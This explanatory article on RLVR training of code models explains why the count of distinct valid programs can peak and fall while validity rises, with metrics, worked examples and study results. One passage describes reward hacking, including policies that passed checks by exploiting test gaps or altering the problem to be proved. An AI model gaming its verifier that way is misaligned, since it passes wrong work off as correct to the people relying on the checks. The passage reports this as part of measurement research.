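# Why the number of distinct valid outputs peaks and then falls when a code generator is trained on verifier rewards

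## What is trained, and when do two valid programs count as different?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on tasks whose answers a machine can check. For code, the verifier may be a compiler, a suite of unit tests, a proof checker or a simulator. The model writes many programs, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2026) notes that the leading coding models rely heavily on this kind of training.

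Training on verifier rewards raises the share of programs that pass. But most programming problems have more than one right answer, and the verifier rewards them all equally. Over a long training run, the number of different passing programs that a model produces in a fixed number of attempts can rise, peak and then fall while the share that pass is still rising. The fall doesn't matter to someone who needs only one working program, but it may be a considerable loss for someone who samples a hundred candidates and keeps the fastest. It may also be a considerable loss for an engineer who runs several independent implementations side by side so that one can cover for another's bug, a use that Jangra and Muresan (2026) single out in *DivAlgo*.

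Explaining the curve requires two preliminaries: what a training step does to the model, and what "different" means.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. The verifier is the automatic check, and validity, written P, is the probability that one program sampled from the policy passes it.

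A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. Instead of training that network, GRPO compares the policy's attempts at the prompt with one another.

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is zero or more. The policy writes eight programs. The verifier runs each against the tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Say two pass. The group's mean reward is then 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, and each program receives an advantage:

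advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage is +1.73 for each of the two programs that passed and −0.58 for each of the six that failed. Every token in a program is assigned that program's advantage. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. The trainer then repeats the process with the next prompt.

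Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive a simple form of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. Each program has a direction in parameter space that makes it more probable. The update for one prompt is the average direction of the valid programs minus the average direction of the invalid ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G programs are valid. For a given difference between the two averages, the update is therefore largest when half the programs are valid. A unanimous group, in which all the programs are valid or all are invalid, produces no update. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no valid program. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups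 at 44% for groups of eight.

Two common variants are Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards the unanimous groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a drawback of the division, which is that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree. But omitting it gives less weight to questions with many failures and a few successes, and those may be worth learning from.

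None of these formulas depends on which valid programs the policy wrote. The two passing programs would each have earned +1.73 whether they were identical text or unrelated algorithms.

Trainers often also add a KL penalty, an entropy bonus, or both to the objective. The KL penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the base model from which training started. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over more next tokens. The standard form of GRPO, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out in full, includes the KL penalty, although a trainer can set β to zero.

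### Three valid programs, and how many solutions they make

Here are three programs, invented for illustration, that solve the summing task.

```python
# A
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s += i
    return s

# B
def total(n):
    acc = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        acc += k
    return acc

# C
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

These programs are three solutions if we compare their text, but only one if we compare what they return, because all three give 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Most programmers would probably count two, because A and B add up the numbers in a loop and differ only in their names, while C uses a formula. A mode is a class of valid outputs that a stated rule treats as the same solution, and the number of modes depends on the rule at least as much as on the model.

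Comparing exact text is the easiest rule to apply and the least useful, since a policy could raise its count of distinct programs just by renaming variables. Counting shared words is little better. Le Bronnec and colleagues give an example using model-written functions that find the largest value in a mixed list. Two of the functions differ almost only in their variable names, and their word overlap is 0.45. In a second pair, one function keeps a running maximum in a loop and the other first builds a filtered list. Their word overlap is 0.56, so the pair that uses different methods scores as more similar.

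Structural rules fix this. One such rule parses each program into a syntax tree, replaces every name with a placeholder, and compares the trees, so A and B count as identical and C as different. JPlag, which universities use to catch plagiarised homework, similarly breaks a program into tokens that reflect the language's grammar and looks for matching stretches. It scores the renamed pair at 1.00 and the other pair at 0.68. Because these scores are degrees of similarity, counting modes with JPlag requires choosing a cut-off. Le Bronnec and colleagues mostly avoid that choice by reporting JPlag diversity, which is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of sampled programs. They describe it as a measure of repeated implementations and do not claim that it detects equivalent meaning.

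However, comparing programs by structure can make different algorithms look identical and the same algorithm look different. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares two route-planning programs that are identical except that one uses argmin where the other uses argmax. One always travels to the nearest unvisited city and the other to the farthest, yet their syntax trees have a similarity score of 1.0. Pairs that carry out the same procedure in different code, such as recursive and iterative versions of depth-first search, average only 0.76.

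Embeddings are a third option. A trained model turns each program into a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how alike the programs are. Jangra and Muresan use the Vendi score to summarise these similarities across a set of programs. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity table's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. It ranges from 1, when all n programs are alike, to n, when all are unlike. If an embedding placed A and B on the same point and C at a right angle to them, the score for the three programs would be 1.89. The score is only as reliable as the embedding. On the pairs that Zhang and Lu assembled, one code-embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.99 to lookalike programs with different behaviour and results, and 0.90 to differently written programs with the same behaviour. The programs with the same behaviour should have scored higher. Jangra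 and Muresan trained their own embedding on pairs that large models had labelled. Its agreement with a panel of six such models rose from 0.686 to 0.727, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is hardly enough to trust the embedding on any single pair.

The fourth rule ignores the code and compares outputs on test inputs. On an ordinary programming task, every valid program returns the required outputs, so this rule puts them all in one mode and counts insertion sort and bubble sort as the same solution. The rule is useful only when the task leaves the output open. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, made such tasks by deleting the objective from 108 competition problems, leaving only a description of the inputs and a function signature. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every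 test input, and two valid programs are the same if they return the same things.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use the same idea in the Python part of ModeBench, their benchmark of tasks with many right answers. One prompt asks for a one-line function that returns, for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. The list of four returned divisors is the mode. Since 18 has four such divisors and the others have two each, the prompt admits 32 modes. Any program that returns 2, 2, 7 and 3 belongs to one mode however it is written, and a program that returns 13 in place of 7 belongs to another. This rule is cheap and leaves nothing to a judge's taste. But returning 13 where another program returns 7 is not what a software engineer would usually mean by a second approach.

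Rules that compare programs by their outputs also depend on which inputs are tested. At n = −2, program A returns 0 and program C returns 1, but the task excludes negative numbers, so no fair test would show the difference. Shypula and colleagues accept this weakness because missing test inputs can only make different programs look the same, which can make their diversity figures too low but never too high.

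People usually want to count algorithms. Zhang and Lu come closest to automating this for one class of problems. They record the intermediate states that a program passes through, such as the half-sorted list after each step, and compare the sequences. This separates bubble sort from quicksort and groups the two versions of depth-first search together. The method needs intermediate states to record, and program C has none. Jangra and Muresan had a language model label each program by paradigm, technique and data structure, from lists of 13, 64 and 22 entries. Their benchmark holds 7,623 pairs of human solutions that they had already selected as algorithmically different, using language models as judges. In 675 of those pairs, both programs received the same labels in all three categories.

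A claim that training has made a model lose some of its solutions means little unless it states the rule for counting two programs as different, and it is more convincing if it holds under other rules. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with coarser definitions of a mode. Most of the effects they report held up, and the Python results were the most sensitive to the change.

### Four measures

Given a rule for grouping valid programs into modes, let q_c be mode c's share of the valid probability, so that the shares sum to 1. If P is the probability that a sample is valid, a single sample falls in mode c with probability P·q_c.

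- pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k is the probability that at least one of k samples is valid.
- distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K] is the expected number of different valid modes among K samples. Each term is the chance that K samples do not all miss mode c.
- PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c², pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the probability that two valid samples belong to different modes.
- The effective number of modes is exp(H), where H = −Σ_c q_c ln q_c. It is the number of equally likely modes that would have the same entropy.

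d'Aliberti and colleagues set out the first three in this form, and the fourth comes from Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

Only the first two formulas contain P. If P rises while the shares stay fixed, pass@k and every term of distinct@K rise. PCMD and exp(H) don't change, because they describe only the policy's correct outputs. A made-up prompt with three modes shows the difference.

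| Policy | P | Shares of the three modes | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.23 |
| More valid, same shares | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.996 | 1.87 | 0.46 | 2.23 |
| More valid, narrower shares | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.996 | 1.35 | 0.18 | 1.46 |

From the first row to the second, distinct@8 nearly triples, although the policy's preferences among valid programs have not changed. By the third row those preferences are much more lopsided, but distinct@8 is still twice its starting value, so a reader who looked only at that column would conclude that diversity had doubled.

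The confusion arises with real models as well. On the open-ended tasks described above, Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per prompt and counted the different valid ones as a share of the 32. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning on top of supervised fine-tuning scored higher than models with the fine-tuning alone. When the comparison took in only valid programs, the preference-tuned models, a group that includes those trained by reinforcement learning, generally produced more duplicates. Their gain in validity had outweighed the loss in variety. (Preference tuning is a different kind of training from pure RLVR, but the arithmetic is the same.)

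PCMD and exp(H) do not always agree, because PCMD squares the shares and so rare modes barely affect it. Suppose a policy puts 90% of its valid probability on one mode. If the remaining 10% sits on a single alternative, PCMD is 0.18 and exp(H) is 1.38. If it is spread evenly over ten alternatives, PCMD rises only to 0.19, while exp(H) rises to 1.74. A study concerned with rare solutions should therefore report more than PCMD. D'Aliberti and colleagues use "effective number of modes" for 1/(1 − PCMD), which gives 1.85 for the first row of the table, where exp(H) gives 2.23. The two measures are equal only when all the modes are equally likely, so figures given under that name in different papers may not be comparable.

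With m valid programs among n samples, the standard estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of k-sized subsets that contain no valid program. PCMD is estimated as the share of pairs of valid samples that fall in different modes, so it needs at least two valid samples on a prompt. On a prompt that the policy never solves, PCMD is undefined, not zero. As training raises validity, more prompts qualify for the average, and the added prompts may well be harder or have fewer solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 qualifying prompts on each side of a training comparison and weight prompts equally, so that easy prompts with many valid pairs do not dominate. But unless they state otherwise, they average each policy over its own qualifying prompts, and they acknowledge that part of a difference can come from which prompts qualify.

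### Other reasons for variety to fall

From here on, "narrowing" means a fall in diversity among valid outputs, measured separately from validity. It happens as probability concentrates on fewer modes. A language model almost never assigns a program a probability of exactly zero, so a mode that no longer appears in a thousand samples may still have a probability of one in a million.

A harmless loss of invalid outputs can be mistaken for a loss of variety among valid ones. A policy that gets six of every eight programs wrong shows a great deal of variety, but most of it is in the mistakes that training is meant to remove. Yu and colleagues show that the entropy of everything the policy writes is the sum of three terms, and a drop in any of them can lower the total. The terms are the uncertainty over passing or failing, the entropy of the valid outputs weighted by P, and the entropy of the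 invalid outputs weighted by 1 − P. In their experiments on mathematics problems, failed solutions had higher average token entropy than successful ones under all six training methods and at both model sizes. On questions where a model produced enough of both kinds, the gap was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 cases. The entropy curve that trainers usually log would therefore tend to fall as failures disappear, even if the shares of the valid modes never changed. JPlag diversity has the same problem because it averages over all the sampled programs, including the ones that failed.

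Reward hacking is a failure of the verifier in which the policy finds outputs that pass the check without doing the job, for instance by exploiting a gap in the tests. To prevent this, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used rule-based checks such as running the code and kept learned reward models out of the large-scale reasoning stage, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Executable checks reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The total reward included programs that met the intended specification, but also programs that exploited quirks of the prompt, or that altered the problem to be proved and still got past the anti-cheating checks. An increase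 in total reward therefore doesn't show which kind of program is becoming more common.

A successful hack counts as another valid output under all four measures. When it first appears, it may add a mode and raise diversity. If it comes to dominate the outputs, PCMD falls just as it would under narrowing, but the problem is that the programs are wrong, and the remedy is a better verifier. Only reading the programs, or running tests that the policy has never trained against, can distinguish this case from narrowing.

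Collapse into useless text is easier to recognise, because validity falls too. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on a mathematics benchmark at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Accuracy never recovered. Around the collapse, the samples in most groups earned identical rewards, so their advantages were zero and the updates had almost no signal for correcting the policy.

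## How can the number of distinct valid outputs rise and then fall while validity keeps climbing?

The number of distinct valid programs can fall while validity is still climbing because distinct@K depends both on how many of the K samples pass and on how much the passing samples differ. Training on verifier rewards tends to make more samples pass, which raises the count, and to make the passing samples more alike, which lowers it. The count peaks when the increasing similarity starts to lower it by more than the extra passing samples raise it.

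### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has ten valid modes, and a user draws 16 samples at each of three points in a training run. One mode becomes the most probable, and the other nine share the remaining probability of valid outputs equally.

| Stage | P | Favourite's share | Share of each other mode | Valid samples among 16 | distinct@16 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
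| Early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.86 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 15.7 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

In the early stage, each mode has a probability of 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02. The chance that 16 samples all miss it is 0.98^16, or 0.72, so each mode adds 0.28 to the expected count and the ten modes add 2.8. In the late stage, the favourite mode is almost certain to appear and adds 1. Each of the other nine adds only 0.076, so the total is 1.7.

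PCMD falls throughout, so narrowing starts before the count peaks. If the modes' shares had stayed equal, distinct@16 would have been 6.3 in the middle stage and 8.1 in the late one. Narrowing has lowered the count by less than half a mode by the middle stage, which the tripling of validity more than offsets, but by more than six modes by the late stage. The early rise doesn't require the policy to learn new modes, because all ten were equally available at the start and the count was low because four samples in five failed.

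Both effects were large when Shypula and colleagues compared real code models trained with reinforcement learning to those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The reinforcement-learning models were 3.19 standard deviations higher on validity and 2.49 higher on diversity among all samples, but 3.12 lower on diversity among valid programs alone. Because these figures come from finished models, we can't use them to locate a peak during training.

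On mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the starting policy's effective number of modes, exp(H), remained after one pass through the training data. Across six training methods and two model sizes, between 83.7% and 99.9% remained. In the invented example, 88% remains at the middle stage, when distinct@16 has more than doubled, and 13% remains at the late stage. The number of distinct valid outputs can therefore still be rising at the retention levels Yu and colleagues found. Their estimates use one seed per run and rely on a language model to judge which solutions are sound.

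Very small models do reach something like the late stage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy policies that choose each token based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models. Under a weak KL penalty, validity rose from between 0.25 and 0.42 to an average of 0.996, while entropy fell towards zero. When nearly every output is valid, too few failures remain to explain a change in total entropy, so the valid outputs themselves must have become less varied.

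### The condition for the peak

Let p_c = P·q_c be the probability of mode c in a single sample. As training time t passes, the count changes at the rate

d(distinct@K)/dt = K · Σ_c (1 − p_c)^(K−1) · dp_c/dt

The factor (1 − p_c)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K − 1 samples all miss mode c. It weights each change in p_c, so making a mode more likely hardly raises the count when the other samples almost always include it, but raises the count much more when they usually miss it.

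In the middle stage of the example, the favourite has a weight of 0.063 and each of the other modes has a weight of 0.478. Adding one percentage point to the favourite's probability raises distinct@16 by 0.010, while taking one point from the other modes lowers it by 0.077. The favourite must gain about 7.5 points for every point the others lose to keep distinct@16 level.

The count peaks when the weighted sum passes through zero on its way from positive to negative:

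Σ_c (1 − p_c)^(K−1) · dp_c/dt = 0

Validity changes by the unweighted sum, Σ_c dp_c/dt, which can be well above zero when the count is level. With the middle-stage weights, the count is level when the favourite gains 7.5 points and the others together lose 1, so validity rises by 6.5 points. If the others instead lose more than 1 point but less than 7.5, the count falls while validity keeps rising.

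The weights are never negative, so the count can't fall unless at least one mode's probability falls. A drop in a mode's share of valid outputs isn't enough, because rising validity can outweigh it. Between the early and middle stages, the share of each of the nine other modes falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but its probability rises from 0.020 to 0.048 because validity triples. By the late stage, its probability has fallen to 0.0049, about a quarter of its early value.

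A mode becomes rarer when its share falls by a larger factor than validity grows, which is why the rise usually comes first. From P = 0.20, validity can still grow fivefold, so a mode can lose up to four-fifths of its share by the time P reaches 1 without becoming rarer. From P = 0.60, validity can grow by only two-thirds, so a mode that loses more than 40% of its share becomes rarer. When P is close to 1, the favourite can gain very little probability except by taking it from the other valid modes.

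Since dp_c/dt = q_c·dP/dt + P·dq_c/dt, the two opposed effects can be written separately:

- gain from validity = K · (dP/dt) · Σ_c (1 − p_c)^(K−1) · q_c
- change from shifting shares = K · P · Σ_c (1 − p_c)^(K−1) · dq_c/dt

The gain from validity is never negative while P is rising. The change from shifting shares is negative whenever share moves from a rarer mode to a more common one, because the rarer mode has the larger weight. The two cancel at the peak. If the shares stay fixed, every dq_c/dt is zero and only the gain from validity remains, so the number of distinct valid outputs can't peak while validity rises, whatever the value of K.

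Nor can a peak occur at K = 1. Every weight is then 1 and the shares always sum to 1, so moving share around has no effect and the count is simply P. At K = 2 the formula becomes

distinct@2 = 2P − P²(1 − PCMD)

which is the expected number of valid samples, less the probability that both are valid and belong to the same mode. In the example it goes from 0.40 to 1.15 and then 1.08, so two samples are already enough to produce a fall.

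### The peak depends on how many samples are drawn

The same three policies give very different curves at different values of K.

| K | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 2.13 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 2.76 | 5.85 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 7.26 | 9.61 | 3.43 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.93 |

At K = 4 the late policy still looks more diverse than the early one, but at K = 16 it looks less diverse. At K = 1,000 the curve is almost flat, because a mode with a probability of 0.0049 nearly always appears in a thousand samples. The timing of the peak can also depend on K. If each mode's probability changes linearly from one stage to the next, distinct@16 peaks at the middle stage, where P is 0.60, while distinct@2 keeps rising until P is about 0.77.

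A larger K makes the count more sensitive to rarer modes. The timing of the peak then depends on when those modes start to lose probability, so a larger K doesn't always make the peak come earlier. A chart is most useful when its K matches the number of candidates someone plans to draw.

The choice of K also matters in measured data. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew up to 64 responses per problem from trained policies. On PantryPlan, a task that asks for a workable set of ingredients, drawing 64 responses instead of 8 revealed 0.42 to 1.02 more modes per prompt. The ranking of two training methods could also change with the number of responses, although that comparison used only two seeds. On MathIR, an algebra task, 64 responses from a trained policy still gave at most one mode per problem at the second difficulty level. Larger samples reveal more modes only if those modes have kept enough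 probability to be sampled.

### The rule for sameness can remove the peak

Whether the count peaks depends on the rule for grouping programs, even when the policy is the same. If a very coarse rule puts all ten modes of the example into one class, the count equals pass@16, which can't fall while validity rises. If a very fine rule compares exact text and no two programs ever match, the count equals the number of valid samples, which rises from 3.2 to 9.6 to 15.7. A rule in between, which merges the ten modes into five pairs, gives 2.4, 4.2 and 1.6, a lower peak than in the original example.

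On longer programs, comparing exact text behaves like the very fine rule. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found exact matches between complete programs too rare to estimate and compared their structure instead. The two rules can give very different counts. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studied repeated rewriting by a language model rather than reinforcement learning. Under one prompt, a chain of 300 rewriting steps produced an average of 52 different programs but only 1.7 different structural skeletons.

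Comparisons between training methods can be just as sensitive. On ModeBench's Python tasks, d'Aliberti and colleagues tried a coarser rule that counts a divisor and its partner as the same answer, so 2 and 9 are one answer for 18. At the second difficulty level, this rule shrank the gap in distinct@8 between training with and without replay from 0.431 to 0.075. With a more neutrally worded prompt, the gap stayed at 0.556 under the coarser rule. Because the gap depends so much on both the rule and the prompt, it is hard to interpret as a general change in variety.

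Charts that count distinct outputs without checking whether they are valid may not show the rise. Before training, eight responses from d'Aliberti and colleagues' smallest model on the Python tasks contained 7.99 distinct texts on average, so a count of all texts had almost no room to grow. Such a count can also fall because failures are disappearing. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped 128 samples per problem by textual similarity and found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of groups among incorrect programs. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) plots the share of valid programs and the ratio of unique programs to all programs as separate curves, which don't show how many of the unique programs are valid.

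Dividing the number of modes by the number of valid samples creates the opposite problem. If the ten modes in the example kept equal shares throughout, this ratio would still fall from 0.86 to 0.52 as P rose from 0.20 to 0.98, because larger samples contain more repeats. Shypula and colleagues had this problem when comparing differently sized sets of valid programs, so they used a measure based on pairs. D'Aliberti and colleagues instead fix the number of valid samples and calculate how many modes they would contain. With three valid samples at each stage, the example gives 2.7, 2.6 and 1.1 modes, which is a decline from the start with no initial rise.

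### An average can hide the prompts that have narrowed

Prompts go through these stages at different times. An easy prompt may be in the late stage when a hard one has barely begun to improve, and a chart of the average combines their curves.

A hypothetical test set has 100 prompts, each with ten valid modes and the same three stages as before. Between two checkpoints, 40 prompts move from the middle stage to the late one and 60 move from early to middle. Average validity rises from 0.36 to 0.75 and average distinct@16 rises from 4.0 to 4.2, even though distinct@16 falls from 5.9 to 1.7 on each of the 40 easier prompts. Average PCMD does show this loss, falling from 0.89 to 0.55.

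The peak of an average curve therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Adding hard prompts to the test set can delay the peak, and removing them can make it come earlier, even if the policy is the same. PCMD is less affected by the mix, though newly solved prompts can shift its average too. Tracking the same prompts throughout training, grouped by initial validity, would make it clearer whether the policy or the mix had changed.

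Average distinct@K can also rise because a policy solves more prompts, each in only one way. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting pass@K from distinct@K, which leaves the expected number of modes beyond the first. They found that total distinct@8 could increase even as the number of these extra modes declined. They also counted the prompts that a policy solved in more than one way. For a three-billion-parameter model on the Python tasks, that count fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

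### Where a rise should be visible

The number of distinct valid outputs rises visibly only if initial validity is low and the policy can reach many modes. The number of modes in K samples can't exceed the number of valid samples, so distinct@K is at most K·P. It is also at least P, because a single sample gives P modes on average. Both bounds hold for averages over prompts, and together they guarantee a net rise in some runs, however much the policy narrows.

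In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the share of held-out attempts that passed rose from 3.1% to 68.8% on SWE-Proof annotation repair, a task with a proof checker as verifier. Average distinct@16 therefore rose from at most 0.50 to at least 0.69, however the passing attempts were divided among distinct outputs. It may have risen much higher in between and then fallen. On DafnyBench, another proof-checking benchmark in the paper, the initial policy could already prove a good fraction of what many of the problems required. An early rise should be smaller there, to the extent that those partial proofs reflect complete programs that pass.

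Distinct@16 has more room to grow when a prompt has more valid modes. If P is 0.20 and a prompt has two equally likely modes, 16 samples find 1.6 of them on average, and the count can never pass 2. With a hundred equally likely modes, distinct@16 starts at 3.2 and could reach 14.9 if validity became perfect and the shares stayed equal. But only modes that the policy can realistically sample contribute to this early growth. If a prompt has a hundred valid algorithms and the base model gives 98 of them a probability of one in a million each, those 98 add almost nothing.

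When initial validity is high, the number of distinct valid outputs should mostly fall. With ten equally likely modes and P = 0.90, distinct@16 starts at 7.8, and perfect validity could add only 0.4. If the policy then narrows to the middle-stage shares from the example while P rises to 0.98, distinct@16 falls to 7.6. When validity started at 0.20, the count doubled despite the same narrowing.

Some policies start with even less validity to gain. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, for eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were valid, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Because the answers were already valid, further training could raise that average only by spreading probability more evenly over the valid colourings, and rewarding every valid colouring equally doesn't encourage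 that.

A low starting validity doesn't guarantee a hump either. If the favourite gains partly at the expense of the other valid modes from the first update, and their loss is large enough after weighting, distinct@K falls from the beginning. Even then, the count at a given K can't drop below P.

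## What do training runs on code and other checkable outputs show?

A trainer could record the curve in a real run by sampling the policy at regular checkpoints, discarding invalid outputs, sorting the rest into modes and plotting the number of modes. Most studies record something similar instead. D'Aliberti and colleagues come closest. They sampled each policy after every half pass through its training data, and they report PCMD throughout training and distinct@8 before and after it. Le Bronnec and colleagues plot the JPlag diversity of all sampled programs, valid or not. Other studies track the share of unique programs, next-token entropy, or pass@10.

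These records can show that variety fell, and sometimes when it fell. The reported numbers don't include the training step or height of any peak in distinct valid outputs. We can't infer these from the starting and final counts, because a count that ends higher than it started may have been higher still in between.

### ModeBench: more valid answers, fewer kinds of them

ModeBench provides the clearest measurements because its verifier returns the mode of each output that passes. The Python factor tasks are one of its five problem types.

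| Task | What the policy writes | Valid outputs share a mode if they have the same | Known modes per test prompt, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices | Colouring | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target number | Expression, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | A one-line function | Outputs on four test inputs | 229.4 (16–1,512) |
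| MathIR | A sequence of algebra steps | Intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice from six ingredients | Set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

Only the Python tasks require code in the ordinary sense. The others are planning, arithmetic and algebra problems that test the same mechanism. Each kind of problem has 384 training prompts and 128 test prompts at its first difficulty level. In the main experiments, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained for eight passes through the prompts, with 16 attempts at a prompt for each update. They repeated nearly every run with five random seeds.

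They trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, with Dr. GRPO and with MaxRL, which gives each success more weight when successes are rare. PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The drop mentioned earlier, from 73 Python prompts solved in several ways to as few as 22, occurred when this model was trained with Dr. GRPO.

Across three models of half a billion to three billion parameters, the share of valid responses rose after Dr. GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and task. But under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the average number of modes beyond the first in eight responses to a prompt fell by 98–99% for the smallest model and by 42–72% for the two larger ones. Average distinct@8 could still rise despite this loss of alternatives.

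On PantryPlan, the PCMD of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 0.91 before training to 0.000 after Dr. GRPO. On the Python tasks, its eight responses to a prompt were nearly all different at the start and identical by the end in all five runs. The Python result includes wrong answers, however. In a separate comparison of settings, two runs with the standard settings ended with pass@8 of 1.000 and 0.172. If the second policy also repeated one text per prompt, it was repeating a wrong function on more than four-fifths of the prompts. Only the first run could count as narrowing to fewer valid outputs on most prompts.

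Average PCMD could also have fallen because the set of qualifying prompts changed. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 fresh responses per prompt on the graph-colouring and PantryPlan tasks, and compared policies only on prompts that both had solved at least twice. PCMD still fell after Dr. GRPO for all three models on both tasks, and in each of the 30 runs, so the changing set of prompts does not explain the fall, at least on these two tasks.

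It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary programming, because the prompts ask for a final answer with no visible reasoning and the answers are very short. A PantryPlan answer is six binary digits, so a strong preference about a few tokens is enough to fix the mode. A fifty-line program involves many more choices, and some of them can still vary after the policy has converged on one method.

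### Ordinary programming tasks: a smaller and less regular fall

On standard programming benchmarks, training on correctness alone usually makes programs more alike, but there are many exceptions. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B separately on MBPP, a set of short beginner-level Python tasks, and on two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and TACO. They drew 200 programs for each of 915 test prompts and compared every trained policy with its base model on each prompt, which gave 2,745 comparisons across the three models.

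Validity rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. JPlag diversity fell in 57.2% of the comparisons and rose in 36.1%, with an average drop of 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The embedding-based Vendi score fell in 65.3% and rose in 33.3%.

These percentages are less certain than 2,745 comparisons might suggest, because the comparisons all come from nine combinations of model and dataset. When Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TACO with five different seeds, the final JPlag diversity had a standard deviation of 0.049, slightly more than the average change across the study. A change of that size in a single run could easily be due to chance. The figures also include failed programs, so some of the fall may come from the models producing fewer of them.

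In one run the path is clear. For Qwen3-4B on MBPP, JPlag diversity declined steadily as pass@1 improved. There was no early rise, but JPlag diversity averages over pairs of programs and doesn't count valid ones, so extra passes needn't raise it. Le Bronnec and colleagues call the pattern across models and datasets heterogeneous, and the trained policies did end up in quite different places:

| Model | Training and test set | pass@1 | JPlag diversity, all programs | JPlag diversity, correct programs | Effective clusters, correct programs |
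|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MBPP | 72.4% | 0.301 | 0.275 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests | 16.8% | 0.396 | 0.315 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | TACO | 24.0% | 0.357 | 0.274 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP | 79.1% | 0.305 | 0.275 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | CodeContests | 17.4% | 0.370 | 0.279 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | TACO | 29.2% | 0.337 | 0.263 | 1.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | MBPP | 64.8% | 0.555 | 0.502 | 13.2 |
| Olmo3-7B | CodeContests | 14.5% | 0.465 | 0.335 | 1.8 |
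| Olmo3-7B | TACO | 26.3% | 0.426 | 0.326 | 2.2 |

The last column gives exp(H) over groups of programs whose JPlag similarity exceeds 0.7. All values are for policies after training. Le Bronnec and colleagues don't list the correct-only values for the base models, so we can't tell from the table how much variety among valid programs each policy lost.

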